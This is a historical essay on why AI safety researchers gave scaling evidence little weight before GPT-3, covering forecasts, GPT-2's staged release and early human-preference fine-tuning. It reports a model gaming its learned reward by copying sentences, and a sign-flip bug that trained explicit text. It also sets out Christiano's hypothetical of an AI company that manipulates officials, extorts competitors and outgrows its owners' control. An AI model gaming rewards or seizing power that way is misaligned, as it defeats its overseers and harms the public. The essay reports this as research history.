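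In November 2016, before any of the scaling studies appeared, Paul Christiano urged researchers to prepare for what he called prosaic AGI, a system that can replicate human behaviour but involves no fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. He thought it should probably be the largest focus of alignment research, and he later co-wrote the debate and amplification papers.

Christiano put the chance that developers would build prosaic AGI at more than 10%. If it was possible at all, he saw a significant chance of broadly human-level systems within 10 to 20 years. He wrote that one lesson of the previous 30 years was that learning algorithms with a lot of computation and data did surprisingly well compared with methods that required an understanding of how to think. Sutton made nearly the same historical argument in 2019.

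He expected developers to train such a system by reinforcement learning, using a reward that is easy to measure. He imagined an automated company that maximizes profit. It might produce cheaper goods, but it might also manipulate officials and extort competitors. Its shareholders could benefit as long as they controlled its hardware and reward signal, but a sufficiently capable company could become more powerful than its owners or the police. Developers could agree to limit such systems, but anyone who broke the agreement would gain an advantage.

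Christiano disagreed that it was too early to start working on alignment. He argued that researchers could already write down programs that might become very capable with enough computation, but they had no comparable programs for alignment, and he doubted that further progress in AI would supply them. He also thought the details of the eventual system mattered less than people supposed. If there were four equally likely designs, each needing a completely different solution, someone who picked one to work on would have a one-in-four chance of being right, so knowing the design in advance would make the work at most four times as productive. He guessed that an hour of alignment research was worth ten times as much if powerful AI arrived within 15 years, because fewer people would have time to work on the problem.

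Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought that nobody could align prosaic AGI and that safety required a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano answered that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution. He added that if prosaic AGI could not be aligned, researchers needed to establish that early, because people would then have to coordinate to avoid building it.

The Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety, republished the argument in November 2018. The argument shows that some safety researchers were planning for AGI built from existing methods. But Christiano did not make a prediction from scaling curves or give a formula relating computation to ability, and he thought the most likely route to AGI was reinforcement learning rather than predicting text.

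### What machine learning researchers expected

The most influential forecast of the period came from a survey of people who built AI systems, few of whom specialized in safety. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. In May and June 2016, 352 of them (21%) replied. Respondents had fewer citations on average than non-respondents, but the two groups differed little in seniority or country of origin.

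Most participants estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some gave the years by which they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of this, and others gave the probability after 10, 25 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average curve reached a 10% chance after 9 years and a 50% chance after 45.

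A random subset instead estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Their average forecast was a 10% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 122 years. The two forecasts are inconsistent, because machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. Answers to the first question also varied greatly by region. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia gave a 50% chance within 30 years, and those who had been undergraduates in North America gave a 50% chance within 74 years.

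Small groups of respondents also estimated when AI would reach particular milestones.

| Milestone | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 |
| Write simple Python programs from a specification and examples | 2024 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 |
| Write a bestselling book | 2049 |
| Match the best contestants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 |
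| Routinely produce and prove theorems worthy of top journals | 2059 |

The forecasts for everyday language and simple programming were close, but the proofs of 2026 came decades before the dates forecast for mathematics. In 2016, respondents expected AI to learn many separate skills soon but the full set much later.

After reading an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that highly advanced AI could be dangerous, 70% of respondents said it pointed to at least a moderately important problem. But only about 8% thought working on the problem at the time was more valuable than working on other problems in the field. The median respondent gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

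The survey closed a year before Google published its study of 300 million images, so its results cannot show how experts reacted to the scaling evidence. Long forecasts were also not new. According to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), most respondents to a 1973 survey expected something like human-level machine intelligence to take 50 years or more.

### Yudkowsky's argument that no agreed warning would come

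Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, took the inconsistency in Grace and colleagues' survey as a sign that the experts had no real basis for their answers. His essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, which MIRI announced in its *October 2017 Newsletter*, argued against waiting for a clear sign before working on alignment.

The title of Yudkowsky's 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" refers to a 1968 experiment in which smoke slowly filled a room. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky argued that people hesitate mainly because they fear looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, but it makes reacting socially acceptable. He argued that no event would do the same for AGI, because experts could always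 dispute what an advance meant.

Yudkowsky added that even leading inventors had misjudged how close they were to success. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years away, and they flew two years later. At a conference where prominent AI researchers agreed that AGI was far off, Yudkowsky asked for the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two people gave tentative answers. Yudkowsky concluded that most people who made confident forecasts had no model of future progress, rather than a wrong one.

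The essay discusses one result that depended on heavy computation, AlphaGo's victory at Go. Yudkowsky thought it showed that existing techniques would go further towards generality than expected. It also suggested to him that matching human learning with "a ton of gradient descent and a zillion GPUs" was easier than he had thought. But he added, "Not that the method scales to AGI, obviously".

Baidu's power laws, published two months later, would not have helped Yudkowsky's panel judge which tasks a network could do in two years, because the laws predicted only average error. One reader of the essay replied that strong AI would need theoretical breakthroughs as well as larger versions of existing algorithms.

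### Reactions to the growth in compute

OpenAI's measurement of training compute prompted substantial discussion among people interested in AI safety. AI Impacts summarized the figures on its website, adding that it had not verified the calculations. It also published Carey's and Garfinkel's analyses.

In March 2019, *On AI and Compute* brought the debate to LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers wrote, and to the Effective Altruism Forum. Its author had first taken the trend as a sign that powerful AI was closer than expected. After considering Carey's and Garfinkel's objections, the author still thought developers would soon have enough compute for human-level AI, but expected them to wait for better algorithms, and warned that safety researchers would find software breakthroughs harder to monitor and foresee than hardware growth.

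In a footnote, the author went further and wrote that if current algorithms needed only more compute, AGI could in theory be months away. The author said this possibility "completely violates my intuitions of AI progress" but seemed a legitimate position. The post also cited Sutton's essay, published the same month, in a footnote to a passage about whether existing techniques could learn in more complex environments. The scaling hypothesis was therefore under discussion in early 2019, but it was a minor point in this post.

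Commenters on the post used the same evidence in different ways. One, reasoning much as Garfinkel had, trusted forecasts based on visible progress more than comparisons with the brain's computation. Another objected to comparing a training run with one human lifetime, because developers also use computation to find a good network design, a process the commenter compared to evolution. The post's author mentioned that GPT-2 had been far more impressive than AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, but did not analyse how GPT-2's results changed with size.

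### GPT-2's staged release

GPT-2 caused a much more public argument, mainly about misuse. OpenAI announced the model in February 2019 but released only the smallest version, because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or mass-produce spam and abusive posts. OpenAI called this an experiment in responsible disclosure. It released larger versions over the next nine months, which gave it and outside researchers time to look for misuse and study ways to detect machine-written text.

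| Month in 2019 | Largest version released |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

The first three figures differ slightly from those in the GPT-2 paper because OpenAI later corrected its counts.

Some critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to attract publicity. Others complained that academics could not properly examine a model they did not have, while a well-funded group with bad intentions could train its own. The argument that others could train such a model became stronger in August, when two graduate students released their own, about the same size as the full GPT-2. OpenAI published the full version in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

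Defenders could answer that models would become more capable and dangerous, so a cautious precedent was worth setting even if GPT-2 turned out to be mostly harmless. OpenAI recommended that governments track the progress of such systems, but it said it was withholding GPT-2 because people might misuse the model's text. The public dispute was much more about whether GPT-2 was dangerous than about what a model 100 times larger might be able to do.

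### Teaching GPT-2 from human choices

OpenAI's safety researchers also began to use GPT-2 in their experiments. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (September 2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the 2017 method of learning from comparisons to the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The paper's authors included Amodei, Christiano, Irving and Alec Radford, who was also the first author of the GPT-2 paper.

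People read four possible continuations of a text and chose the best. A second network learned to predict their choices, and GPT-2 then learned to write text that this reward network scored highly. Left unchecked, a language model can find nonsense that happens to earn a high score, so the researchers subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

R = r − β × ln(p_new / p_old).

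Here r is the predicted human rating, and p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the new and original models assign to the text. The constant β sets how strongly the new model is penalized for departing from the original. If the new model makes a sentence 100 times as likely as the original did, the penalty is 4.6β.

With only 5,000 comparisons, the method trained GPT-2 to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. People preferred the results to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Using 20,000 comparisons did not clearly improve the results. GPT-2 had apparently learned most of what the task required during pretraining, much as OpenAI's review network had needed few labelled examples to recognize sentiment.

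Summaries were harder, and after 60,000 comparisons the model copied whole sentences in 98% of cases for news articles and 71% for Reddit posts. Copying kept it accurate: the researchers judged 29 of 30 of its news summaries to be accurate, compared with 6 of 30 from the original model. The hired labellers preferred its news summaries to ones written by people 84% of the time, and they liked the article's first three sentences even better. The model had learned what the labellers rewarded, which was not quite what the researchers wanted. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labellers were checking for copied text because this was quick.

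In a more alarming accident, a programming error reversed the signs of both the reward and a penalty, which left the text fluent. Labellers were told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write it whatever the opening. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. They suggested giving every labeller a way to stop a run.

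Ziegler and colleagues said they worked with language for safety reasons, because debate and amplification require people and machines to communicate, and people express complex ideas in words. They thought language models were unlikely to be ready for these methods in full, and they did not measure how model size affected the results of learning from human choices. Still, by September 2019, eight months before OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a safety team was training a large pretrained language model on human judgements.

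## Why safety researchers gave scaling evidence little weight before GPT-3

In May 2020, OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. People who had paid little attention to three years of published scaling curves found it persuasive. Some of the competing explanations for their earlier doubts fit the record much better than others.

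### What GPT-3 could do

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight transformers with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens of text. The largest, GPT-3, had almost the same design as GPT-2, so its new abilities came mainly from its size and its training text.

The researchers gave GPT-3 a task by putting some solved examples into the prompt (the text that the model continues), followed by an unsolved one. The prompt usually had room for 10 to 100 examples. They did not fine-tune the model for any task, so its parameters stayed fixed and any learning from the examples took place while it processed the prompt.

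| Test | Best earlier result | No examples | One example | Several examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 68.0% | 76.2% | 72.5% | 86.4% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 68.0% | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Factual questions (WebQuestions) | 45.5% | 14.4% | 25.3% | 41.5% |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 44.5% | 14.6% | 23.0% | 29.9% |

The earlier systems in the last three rows had an advantage because their developers had fine-tuned them and let them search documents for answers. GPT-2 had answered only about 4% of the questions in the Natural Questions benchmark correctly.

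On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, the prompt included examples showing that the answer had to be a single word. These examples raised GPT-3's accuracy by 10 points but lowered the smallest model's by almost 20, so a researcher who had only small models would have concluded that examples reduce accuracy.

Arithmetic improved abruptly as the models grew. When given examples, the six smallest models, with up to 6.7 billion parameters, solved fewer than 20% of two-digit additions. The 13-billion-parameter model solved more than half, and GPT-3 solved all of them, along with more than 80% of three-digit additions. GPT-3 had probably not memorized the answers, since the researchers searched its training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17.

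The loss of the GPT-3 models fell smoothly as compute increased. It stayed close to a power law up to about a hundred times more compute than OpenAI had covered in January 2020. GPT-3 still did poorly on some tests, including the RACE reading questions.

### Who changed their minds

Some researchers had just concluded that making language models larger was bringing diminishing returns. In early 2020, Bisk and colleagues noted that doubling the size of the largest model, from Nvidia's 8.3 billion parameters to Microsoft's 17 billion, had raised accuracy on the LAMBADA benchmark by only 1.5 points. They wrote that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward". Brown and colleagues quoted this and replied that GPT-3 had gained another 8 points without being given any examples.

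Gwern Branwen (2020), an independent writer, described his change of mind about scaling in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay dated May 28, 2020, and later revised. The hypothesis is that enlarging simple learning systems is enough, or nearly enough, to produce general intelligence. Branwen had been highly sceptical of its advocates when he became interested in AI in the 2000s. More recently, results from models such as Megatron-LM and T5 had made him think that the scaling curves were starting to bend and that going beyond 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify. After GPT-3, he wrote that he had been wrong and the advocates had been right.

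*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) summarizes a discussion in which other specialists found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities came merely from enlarging the model and its training data. A safety researcher who reviewed the GPT-3 paper soon after it appeared called it a powerful demonstration that ordinary training on varied enough tasks could lead to general reasoning, something people had long been "quietly hypothesizing."

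Christiano had less need to revise his views, because he had urged researchers since 2016 to plan for AGI built with existing methods. In a 2021 online exchange, he wrote that GPT-3 was much closer to what he had expected than to Yudkowsky's picture of AI progress. He thought pessimists had weak grounds for predicting that the trends would end.

### Predictable loss and unpredictable abilities

The best explanation for the earlier neglect is that the fitted curves predicted loss, and nobody knew which abilities a given loss would bring. An ability that matters a great deal to people can have almost no effect on average loss. *The Scaling Hypothesis* illustrates this with a sentence about a woman named Janelle, who eats ice cream "because she likes sweet things like ice cream". Any reader would notice if a model wrote "he" instead of "she". But the full sentence has 73 characters, and always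 picking the right pronoun lowers the total loss by only one bit compared with guessing between the two. That is about 0.014 bits per character, or roughly 1% of the best character-level loss that Baidu's researchers cited in 2019.

Branwen estimated that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, and asked what the next such reduction would bring. But the first figure is in bits and the second is in nats. GPT-2's loss was about 2.3 nats, so the reduction was about a quarter. This correction strengthens his point, because the new abilities came with a smaller change in loss than he thought.

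Even Amodei, who led the GPT-3 project, did not foresee all of the model's abilities. He told a16z that he was surprised when it wrote simple Python programs, since Python made up perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the text OpenAI had collected and nobody had made a special effort to include it. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) examined how this combination of predictable loss and unpredictable abilities could cause harm.

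Forecasters have disagreed about how surprising GPT-3 was. In the 2021 exchange, one participant plotted years of results on Penn Treebank and estimated that GPT-3 was only one or two years ahead of the trend. Branwen replied that nobody had used such a plot to predict when models would start learning from examples, and that nobody could say at what loss a model would be able to break into computers. The first participant answered that this counted against trend-based forecasting only if its supporters had predicted that GPT-3's abilities would not appear. Both had a point, but safety researchers needed forecasts of when specific abilities would appear, which Branwen found missing.

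The curves caused little alarm because nobody could tell which abilities would come with a lower loss. That uncertainty did not justify ignoring the curves, since it also meant that nobody could rule out dangerous abilities. The uncertainty was also only partial, because scores on many tests, including TriviaQA, rose smoothly with model size.

### Agents, costs and missing ideas

Many safety researchers pictured dangerous AI as an agent trained by reinforcement learning, like a more general AlphaGo Zero. A model that only continued text did not fit this picture. In a February 2026 interview, Patel's *Dario Amodei*, Amodei recalled that when he first wrote about scaling, language models were only "one among many things". Researchers were also working on robotics, reasoning as a separate problem, and large-scale reinforcement learning for games.

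The focus on agents helps to explain why few people studied GPT-2's curves for signs of danger. It cannot explain indifference to scaling in general, because AlphaGo Zero, an agent, was the largest system on OpenAI's chart of training compute. The focus was also not a mistake in the long run, since developers now pretrain a model on text and then apply reinforcement learning. Amodei told Patel that this second stage shows the same kind of scaling as the first. Branwen argued that the distinction between agents and text predictors was never firm, because a model trained on human writing learns to imitate people who make plans and pursue goals.

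Cost was another reason for doubt. Carey had calculated in 2018 that growth in the compute used for the largest training runs would become unaffordable within years. But those runs used far more compute than language models did. A developer could have trained a language model with 20 times as much compute as Megatron-LM without exceeding AlphaGo Zero's total. Rising costs therefore gave good reason to expect OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time to end, but little reason to expect language models to stop growing.

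The belief that general intelligence would require new ideas had some basis. Branwen admitted that the case for learning intelligence from text had always felt to him like "a magic trick". A model that predicted text perfectly would have to understand what the text was about. But theorists already knew of algorithms that could solve any problem in principle, given a computer bigger than the universe. In practice, learning to reason from text might have required more text than existed, or networks might have stopped improving while still performing poorly, however large they became.

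By the end of 2019 there was some evidence against these possibilities. All four GPT-2 models could still have learned more from their training text, and Nvidia's largest model performed better than its smaller ones. These results made another tenfold increase in size look promising, but they couldn't show that the same approach would lead to general intelligence. It was therefore reasonable to expect that AGI would need new ideas, but less reasonable to assume that language models would remain unimportant until those ideas were found.

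### Research meant to hold for any method

Some safety researchers had chosen problems they expected to matter regardless of how developers built AGI. The clearest example is MIRI's work on agents that are part of the world they reason about. These researchers deliberately gave scaling evidence little weight, and a better forecast of network performance would not have changed the mathematics of their problems.

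Forum commenters in 2020 suggested further reasons a researcher might stay with such work even after GPT-3. Someone who thought nobody could make scaled-up networks safe might focus on the possibility that AGI would arrive later and by another route. Others could not find a useful project on existing systems, or would be much less productive for years if they switched fields.

These reasons concern which problems to work on, but scaling evidence was also relevant to estimating how soon powerful AI might arrive. By Christiano's 2016 estimates, the value of alignment research could depend more on that date than on whether researchers knew the eventual design. Even a researcher whose work didn't depend on the design therefore had good reason to follow scaling results.

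How researchers published the evidence probably played a smaller part. Baidu's 2017 paper was written for hardware designers and engineers, and readers treated it as business advice. That could explain why safety researchers missed it in 2018. This explanation is less convincing for 2019, because OpenAI cited the paper in its widely discussed report on GPT-2 and in its study of batch sizes, which Amodei co-wrote.

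### What OpenAI's believers said in public

The people most confident in scaling worked at OpenAI. Amodei told Patel that he had written a document there called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which argued that clever new methods mattered little and that only a few things did. He thought he had listed seven:

- the amount of compute
- the quantity of data
- the quality and breadth of the data
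- the length of training
- an objective that can keep driving improvement at any scale, such as predicting text or reaching a goal
- two items about keeping the calculations numerically stable, which he described together.

Amodei dated the document to 2017, but he also said GPT-1 "had just come out" when he wrote it, and OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018. He may have meant internal results, since he has said elsewhere that he saw early ones in 2017. He added that Sutton published "The Bitter Lesson" a couple of years later, which fits 2017 better, because the essay appeared only nine months after GPT-1's release. He recited the list from memory at least seven years afterwards, so it is weak evidence for the document's exact contents.

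His accounts of what convinced him also vary.

| Interview | Evidence he emphasized |
|---|---|
| a16z, 2023 | GPT-2, in 2019 |
| Lex Fridman Podcast, 2024 | Early results from GPT-1, in 2017 |
| Big Technology, 2025 | "Very smooth trends" in speech recognition at Baidu |
| Patel, 2026 | His own hypothesis from 2017, though he was still unsure in 2019 |

Each of the first three interviews dates the important evidence earlier than the one before. This could be hindsight, or it could be because the interviewers asked different questions. His statement about 2019 is the most useful for judging outsiders. He told Patel that when he first saw language models scale, it was "a 50/50 thing", though he thought success was much more likely than other people did.

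OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, sounded more certain. *The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes him as saying in summer 2019, "Give it the compute, give it the data, and it will do amazing things." In another remark, undated in the essay, he said that the ideas behind large networks had already existed, but that data, compute and the conviction that combining them would work had been missing. He was looking back on a success, so the second remark is poor evidence of how sure he had been beforehand.

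OpenAI gave the GPT-3 project 50% to 60% of its compute, according to Big Technology. Some of Amodei's colleagues thought he was too concerned with keeping the technology's potential secret. A February 2020 magazine report described another OpenAI project, a system trained on images, text and other data with massive computing resources. According to the report, OpenAI's leaders considered it the most promising route to AGI, and the company barred interns from the meeting where it announced the project to staff.

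Secrecy extended beyond OpenAI. One person later recalled a confidential 2018 talk by people close to Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much of the work on AI safety. The speakers took seriously the possibility that powerful AI would arrive soon, and they wanted to keep this quiet because they feared others would conclude that AI was important without also concluding that it was dangerous. This is one person's memory of a private event, but it suggests that published writing understates how seriously some people took the possibility.

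Still, secrecy cannot explain most of the neglect, because most of the data was public. OpenAI had published its analysis of the growth in compute, its measurements of batch size and the results of all four GPT-2 models. Its chief technology officer had also told Congress that he expected the growth in compute to continue. OpenAI did not disclose its plans or how confident it was.

### Branwen's account of three laboratories

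Branwen thought that belief in scaling, rather than money or talent, separated OpenAI from its competitors. Google had invented the transformer and had more computing power, yet it had not built GPT-3. He described Google Brain, one of the company's two AI laboratories, as too practical and short-term to run such an expensive experiment unless it could improve a product like Google Translate.

In his view, DeepMind held a "weak scaling hypothesis", expecting to reach AGI by finding the right algorithm for each of the brain's functions. Each part might need enormous compute, but researchers would have to invent it first. DeepMind was therefore willing to scale up a method that had already solved a hard problem, as it did with AlphaZero. OpenAI believed the strong version, in which simply enlarging one suitable network produces more sophisticated behaviour. OpenAI also had less to lose, because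 it could never have matched the staff and funding behind DeepMind's approach.

Branwen was inferring these beliefs from outside the laboratories, which were less uniform than he suggested. Google's researchers had trained image networks on 300 million pictures and released T5, which was seven times the size of GPT-2. One commenter cited T5 when predicting that Google might soon train a model with a trillion parameters. Another asked why Google could not already have trained such models privately. Branwen observed that by October 26, 2020, five months after GPT-3, nobody else had announced a model of the same kind with more than 17 billion parameters. But five months is not long to plan and train a very large model, so the delay was weak evidence that other laboratories disbelieved in scaling.

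His essay also wrongly predicted that few organizations would change their research philosophy, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". By 2022 he was writing that several organizations had built their own versions of GPT-3 and that both Google laboratories were prioritizing scaling. These organizations may have lacked conviction about scaling before GPT-3, but they gained it soon afterward.

### Later judgements and unreliable memories

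Accepting the scaling hypothesis did not guarantee accurate forecasts. A 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI system capable of transforming the economy. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, credits the report with being right about scaling and predicting the current AI boom. But the report's central forecast put AGI in the 2050s, which the retrospective no longer considers plausible.

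Part of the error probably came from underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. The report assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three and a half years. Hernandez and Brown had already measured a halving time of 16 months for image recognition. For leading models, Ho and colleagues later estimated that the compute needed for a given result fell sixfold each year, a halving time of less than five months. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) moved the forecast earlier, to a 35% probability by 2036 and 60% by 2050, partly because AI had progressed surprisingly fast.

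Yudkowsky has since argued, while inviting others to correct him, that Open Philanthropy and its allies reached their long timelines through bad reasoning and promoted them at the expense of better views. Defenders of Cotra's report reply that it did not claim high confidence and that Cotra changed the forecast substantially within two years. Yudkowsky's record on scaling is mixed. He had warned since a 2017 essay that AGI might arrive without any warning that people agreed on, but in that essay he also called it obvious that AlphaGo's method would not scale to AGI.

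Memories of these disputes need checking against what people wrote at the time. In a recent discussion of MIRI's history, a commenter described exchanges with Yudkowsky and a colleague from about 2016 to 2018. After looking up the old posts, the commenter added a warning in January 2026 that the description was wrong in important details. Most people who now recall that they expected GPT-3, or that they dismissed it for good reasons, have not published a similar check.

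### What a careful reader could have inferred in December 2019

The table compares GPT-3's results with forecasts that someone could have made in December 2019 from the published scores of the four GPT-2 models. Each forecast comes from fitting a power law to the models' loss or error on a test and extending it to 175 billion parameters.

| Test | Forecast from GPT-2's four sizes | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, several examples |
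|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank, perplexity (lower is better) | 14 | 20.5 | Not measured |
| LAMBADA, accuracy | 82% | 76.2% | 86.4% |

Both forecasts extrapolate from a 13-fold range of model sizes to a model more than 100 times larger than the largest in that range. When given no examples, GPT-3 performed worse than both predicted, but they were right that the improvement would be large.

 

The same reader could have seen from DeepMind's work on Go that such a model was affordable. GPT-2's translations were bad, but they were a first hint that a model could pick up a task from examples in its prompt.

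No published evidence showed how well this kind of learning would work in a larger model, or that the ability to do arithmetic would appear somewhere between 7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Readers at the time also could not have known how fast algorithms would improve, or whether the curves would flatten soon after GPT-3.

The public evidence therefore did not justify confidence in scaling. Amodei, who had seen more evidence than any outsider, put the odds at about even in 2019. But safety researchers did not need confidence to act. In 2016, Christiano had already put the chance of AGI without fundamentally new ideas at more than 10%, and the results of the next three years should have raised that estimate. Even a 10% or 20% chance would have justified assigning a substantial minority of the field to large language models. Only a few teams, mostly at OpenAI, worked on them, and this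 lack of preparation was a bigger mistake than doubting the scaling hypothesis.

### Earlier attention and the race to scale

If more people had worked on language models from 2018, the field could have started earlier on training them from human judgements and testing which abilities appear at which sizes. Some of this work would have been wasted. In 2020, a forum commenter imagined a safety organization founded in 2010 to study scaled-up versions of the best systems of the time. The commenter thought most of its results would have become obsolete, though early successes might have attracted talent and money. A group founded in 2018 would have faced a smaller risk of obsolete results because the transformer remained the dominant design, though the group could not have known it would.

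The main argument against drawing attention to scaling is that doing so would have encouraged more companies to try it. One reader raised this objection to Branwen's comments in 2020, saying they amounted to a persuasive case for other groups to compete with OpenAI. Branwen's essay quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener making a similar point about the atomic bomb. Wiener thought the most important secret was that the bomb could be built at all, because scientists who know a problem has a solution are already halfway to finding it.

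Others replied that Google's executives would have noticed GPT-3 without a forum comment, especially after OpenAI let outside developers use it. The history before 2020 supports this view. Baidu's curves, OpenAI's compute chart and Sutton's essay were all public, but none of them set off a race to build giant language models, whereas GPT-3, a working model, did so within two years. Warnings based on the same curves would probably have had a small effect on companies, though a widely publicized campaign by respected researchers might have had a larger one.

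Safety researchers could also have avoided most of this risk by moving people and funding towards language models without announcing that scaling led to AGI, much as OpenAI's safety team did in 2019 when it began training GPT-2 on human choices.
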